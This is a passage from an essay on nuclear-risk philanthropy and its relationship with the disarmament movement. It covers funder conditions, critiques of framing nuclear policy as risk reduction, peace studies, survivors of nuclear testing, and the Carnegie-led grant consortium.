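Donors may also have steered the field towards technical work. Open Philanthropy paid for climate models of nuclear winter. The Future of Life Institute, which has campaigned for disarmament, spent about $4 million on a 2023 grant programme mostly for research on the effects of nuclear war. Neither choice proves that donors turned campaigners away, and the older foundations supported research too, as MacArthur did when it set out in 1984 to encourage independent work on nuclear issues. But according to Krepon's *Time for a Big Philanthropic Bet*,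 the community that MacArthur, Carnegie and the Ploughshares Fund sustained included activists at the grassroots and in Congress as well as academics and policy organisations. American law also forbids private foundations to earmark grants for lobbying, which pushes all of them towards research and education.

Donors' conditions can also keep the field apart from the movement, even if no one dislikes protest. Carnegie Corporation's *Second Call for Proposals* (2026), issued for a group of funders that includes Longview, requires "a clear, plausible link" between a project's activities and lower risk. Such a link is much easier to describe for a crisis hotline than for a march.

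### Disarmament or risk reduction?

In *The false promise of nuclear risk reduction*, Pelopidas and Egeland (2024) question whether risk is a useful way to think about nuclear policy. They criticise diplomats and arms-control experts, but their argument also applies to Longview and others in the newer field who describe their nuclear work as reducing risk.

*Nuclear risk analysis will not save us*, an OUPblog post by Pelopidas and Egeland, makes three objections to treating nuclear weapons as a risk to be managed. First, analysts cannot know enough about secret arsenals and leaders' decisions to measure the risk. Second, the approach makes people overconfident, and its leading advocates have consistently underestimated the chance of disaster. Third, almost any policy can pass as risk reduction. Officials and experts have used the idea to support deep cuts in arsenals, but also new weapons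 and a return to nuclear testing, and they cannot show which side is right if nobody can measure the risk.

Deterrence adds a further difficulty. A threat to start a nuclear war is hard to believe because carrying it out could be suicidal. Governments make the threat more believable by allowing some chance that a crisis will escalate beyond their control, and a government that relies on that chance can't want the risk of nuclear war to fall to zero.

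Pelopidas and Egeland accept that electronic locks on warheads and better communication in a crisis may do some good. They think people who want such measures, or a promise never to use nuclear weapons first, should simply ask for them on the grounds of moral principle or a general ethic of restraint.

But people who ask for a no-first-use pledge still have to explain why it would help, and most of the explanations are about risk. "Restraint" can be abused in the same way, since a government could call a small new warhead more restrained than the large one it replaces. The objection about measurement is stronger, though it also makes it harder to show that abolition would be safe.

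The Latecomer's *Decreasing the Risk of Nuclear War Is Hard, but Possible* argues that if the United States destroyed all its nuclear weapons overnight, a nuclear war might be less destructive, but a global war would probably become more likely. This is an objection to one country disarming alone, whereas the 2017 treaty is meant for every country. The strategist Thomas Schelling raised a harder problem in 2009. He argued that in a disarmed world, many countries would know how to rebuild their bombs quickly, and in a crisis each would fear that another might finish first. Jonathan Schell had seen the same ability as an advantage, arguing in *The Abolition* (1984) that knowing others could rearm would deter countries from cheating, even with no weapons in place.

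The best argument for abolition is that even a small yearly risk of nuclear war adds up over time. If the chance of nuclear war is 1% a year, the chance of at least one war over a century is about 63%. If risk reduction permanently halves the yearly risk, the chance over a century is still about 39%. To keep it below 5%, governments would have to cut the yearly risk to about one in 2,000 and hold it there through every change of leader. Abolition could do better, but only if the yearly chance that someone rearms and then uses the weapons is even lower.

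Other critics think both sides pay too much attention to the weapons. In *Rethinking a Political Approach to Nuclear Abolition*, Perkovich, Yoshida and Nishida (2025) want governments to focus more on the politics between countries than on the number or type of their weapons. *“Peacecraft” and the Nuclear Policy Dilemma*, a post on the international relations blog Duck of Minerva, complains that experts seek enormous ends by modest means. In its account, whenever someone proposes a larger change, others answer that deterrence forbids it, so experts end up recommending "reasonable but trivial ideas" such as hotlines while the United States spends $1.7 trillion modernising its weapons.

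### Peace studies, test sites and survivors

Universities already had peace and conflict studies, a field that took shape in the 1960s to study how conflicts start and end. Some of its researchers now go beyond suppressing violence and try to change the relationships behind it. Noah Taylor, who teaches peace studies at the University of Innsbruck, told an audience of effective altruists that the two fields had failed to connect. He wanted to use this research on questions such as which kinds of diplomacy and trust-building would do most to keep the United States and China from fighting.

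He was just as critical of his own field, and was surprised that peace researchers had paid so little attention to existential risk. Some of them speak of working in a "200-year present" that spans past and future, but they depend on grants that they must apply for and report on within a year. He also admitted that it is hard to tell whether peace work has succeeded over 20 or 30 years. So existential-risk researchers who had consulted peace studies in 2005 would have found useful ideas about war, but little about extinction and little proof of what works.

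In *Existential Risks in Peace and Conflict Studies*, Taylor (2023) traces both fields to the world wars, Hiroshima and the anti-nuclear movements. He concludes that long-term survival and peace depend on each other, and calls for a "big peace" that includes both.

Another group of critics says that the field dropped the movement's concern for people already harmed by nuclear weapons. The American tests in the Marshall Islands and the Soviet tests in Kazakhstan exposed people to radiation without giving them a say. Beard and Bronson add that governments drove Indigenous peoples off their land for test sites, and that many of them worked for low wages in uranium mines, which badly damaged their health. Black American campaigners feared that the United States would use the bomb selectively against people who were not white. Martin Luther King said that the choice was now "nonviolence or nonexistence"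 in his last speech, in 1968.

By contrast, Bostrom wrote in 2002 that even the worst disasters so far were "mere ripples on the surface of the great sea of life". Beard and Torres took their title from this line. He meant that humanity as a whole had recovered, and he acknowledged that the disasters were tragic for the people affected. Joshua Schuster and Derek Woods, in *Calamity Theory* (2021), object that a definition on this scale pushes colonial genocides out of view. Tom Hobson and Olaf Corry warned in 2023 that a few powerful countries could pursue their own interests in the name of protecting humanity, a concern closely related to Cremer and Kemp's worry about who defines the danger.

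A defender of the field can reply that studying extinction does not imply that lesser disasters are unimportant, just as a cancer researcher does not dismiss heart disease. Extinction would also leave no survivors to testify. This reply is fair about research but weaker about politics, because campaigners who relied on testimony achieved a ban on nuclear weapons. In 2013 and 2014 governments held three conferences on the weapons' humanitarian effects, where survivors spoke, and these led to the 2017 treaty. The treaty requires its members to help victims of nuclear use and testing and to clean up contaminated land, although no nuclear-armed country has joined it.

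Professional nuclear experts also differ less sharply from the newer field than the grassroots movement does. People interviewed for the MacArthur evaluation said that the nuclear field had systematically excluded under-represented groups. A few MacArthur-funded organisations had noticed that women and people of colour who had recently entered the field were the first to leave, because of limited funding and poor working conditions.

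### Those who joined the campaign

The Future of Life Institute is the main exception. In April 2016 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, voted unanimously to keep the city's $1 billion pension fund out of companies that make nuclear weapons. The mayor announced the decision at a Massachusetts Institute of Technology conference that the institute had helped organise. The institute also promoted divestment to individual investors. One city's pension fund is too small to affect a large arms manufacturer, so the purpose was mainly to make the business less respectable.

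The institute's 2017 letter supporting the ban treaty applied the same idea to governments. Countries had already banned biological and chemical weapons, and the signers wanted nuclear weapons to carry a similar stigma. They wrote that scientists "bear a special responsibility for nuclear weapons" because scientists invented them. The Franck committee had claimed this duty in 1945, and now a body from the newer field used it to argue for abolition. More than 70 countries have since joined the treaty.

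Beard and Bronson went further in 2023, writing that grassroots efforts, "and even civil disobedience", may be essential for managing existential risk. They quote Bertrand Russell's argument that people wrongly believe they can do nothing about their government's policies, and that mass disobedience could force leaders to change course. They see the same justification in the protests of the climate group Extinction Rebellion. Bronson was president of the Bulletin at the time, so this defence of civil disobedience came partly from the older tradition.

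Contact between the field and the movement has grown more through funding than through protest. In April 2025, Carnegie Corporation (2025) announced a consortium with up to $10.2 million in initial funding. Its members included Longview and Founders Pledge, a charity close to effective altruism. The Global Challenges Foundation, a Swedish funder of work on global catastrophic risk, joined later. Robichaud managed Carnegie's nuclear grants for more than a decade before moving to Longview. He told Axios that people might look back on this as the time when the field "was revitalized" (*Carnegie consortium commits $10.2 million to decipher nuke risks*, 2025).

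The last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, New START, expired in February 2026, and the consortium opened its second round of grants that April. The funders had joined together and planned the round before the treaty lapsed, but its expiry made the work more urgent. In the first round, nearly 500 applicants competed for $5.4 million, according to Longview Philanthropy's *Nuclear Weapons Policy Fund*, and the funders found more than $68 million worth of proposals promising. The Carnegie Corporation's list of winners includes a $680,000 project on deterrence and managing escalation at the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, and a $190,000 project on relations between China and the West at the Carnegie Endowment, neither of which mentions disarmament in its title.
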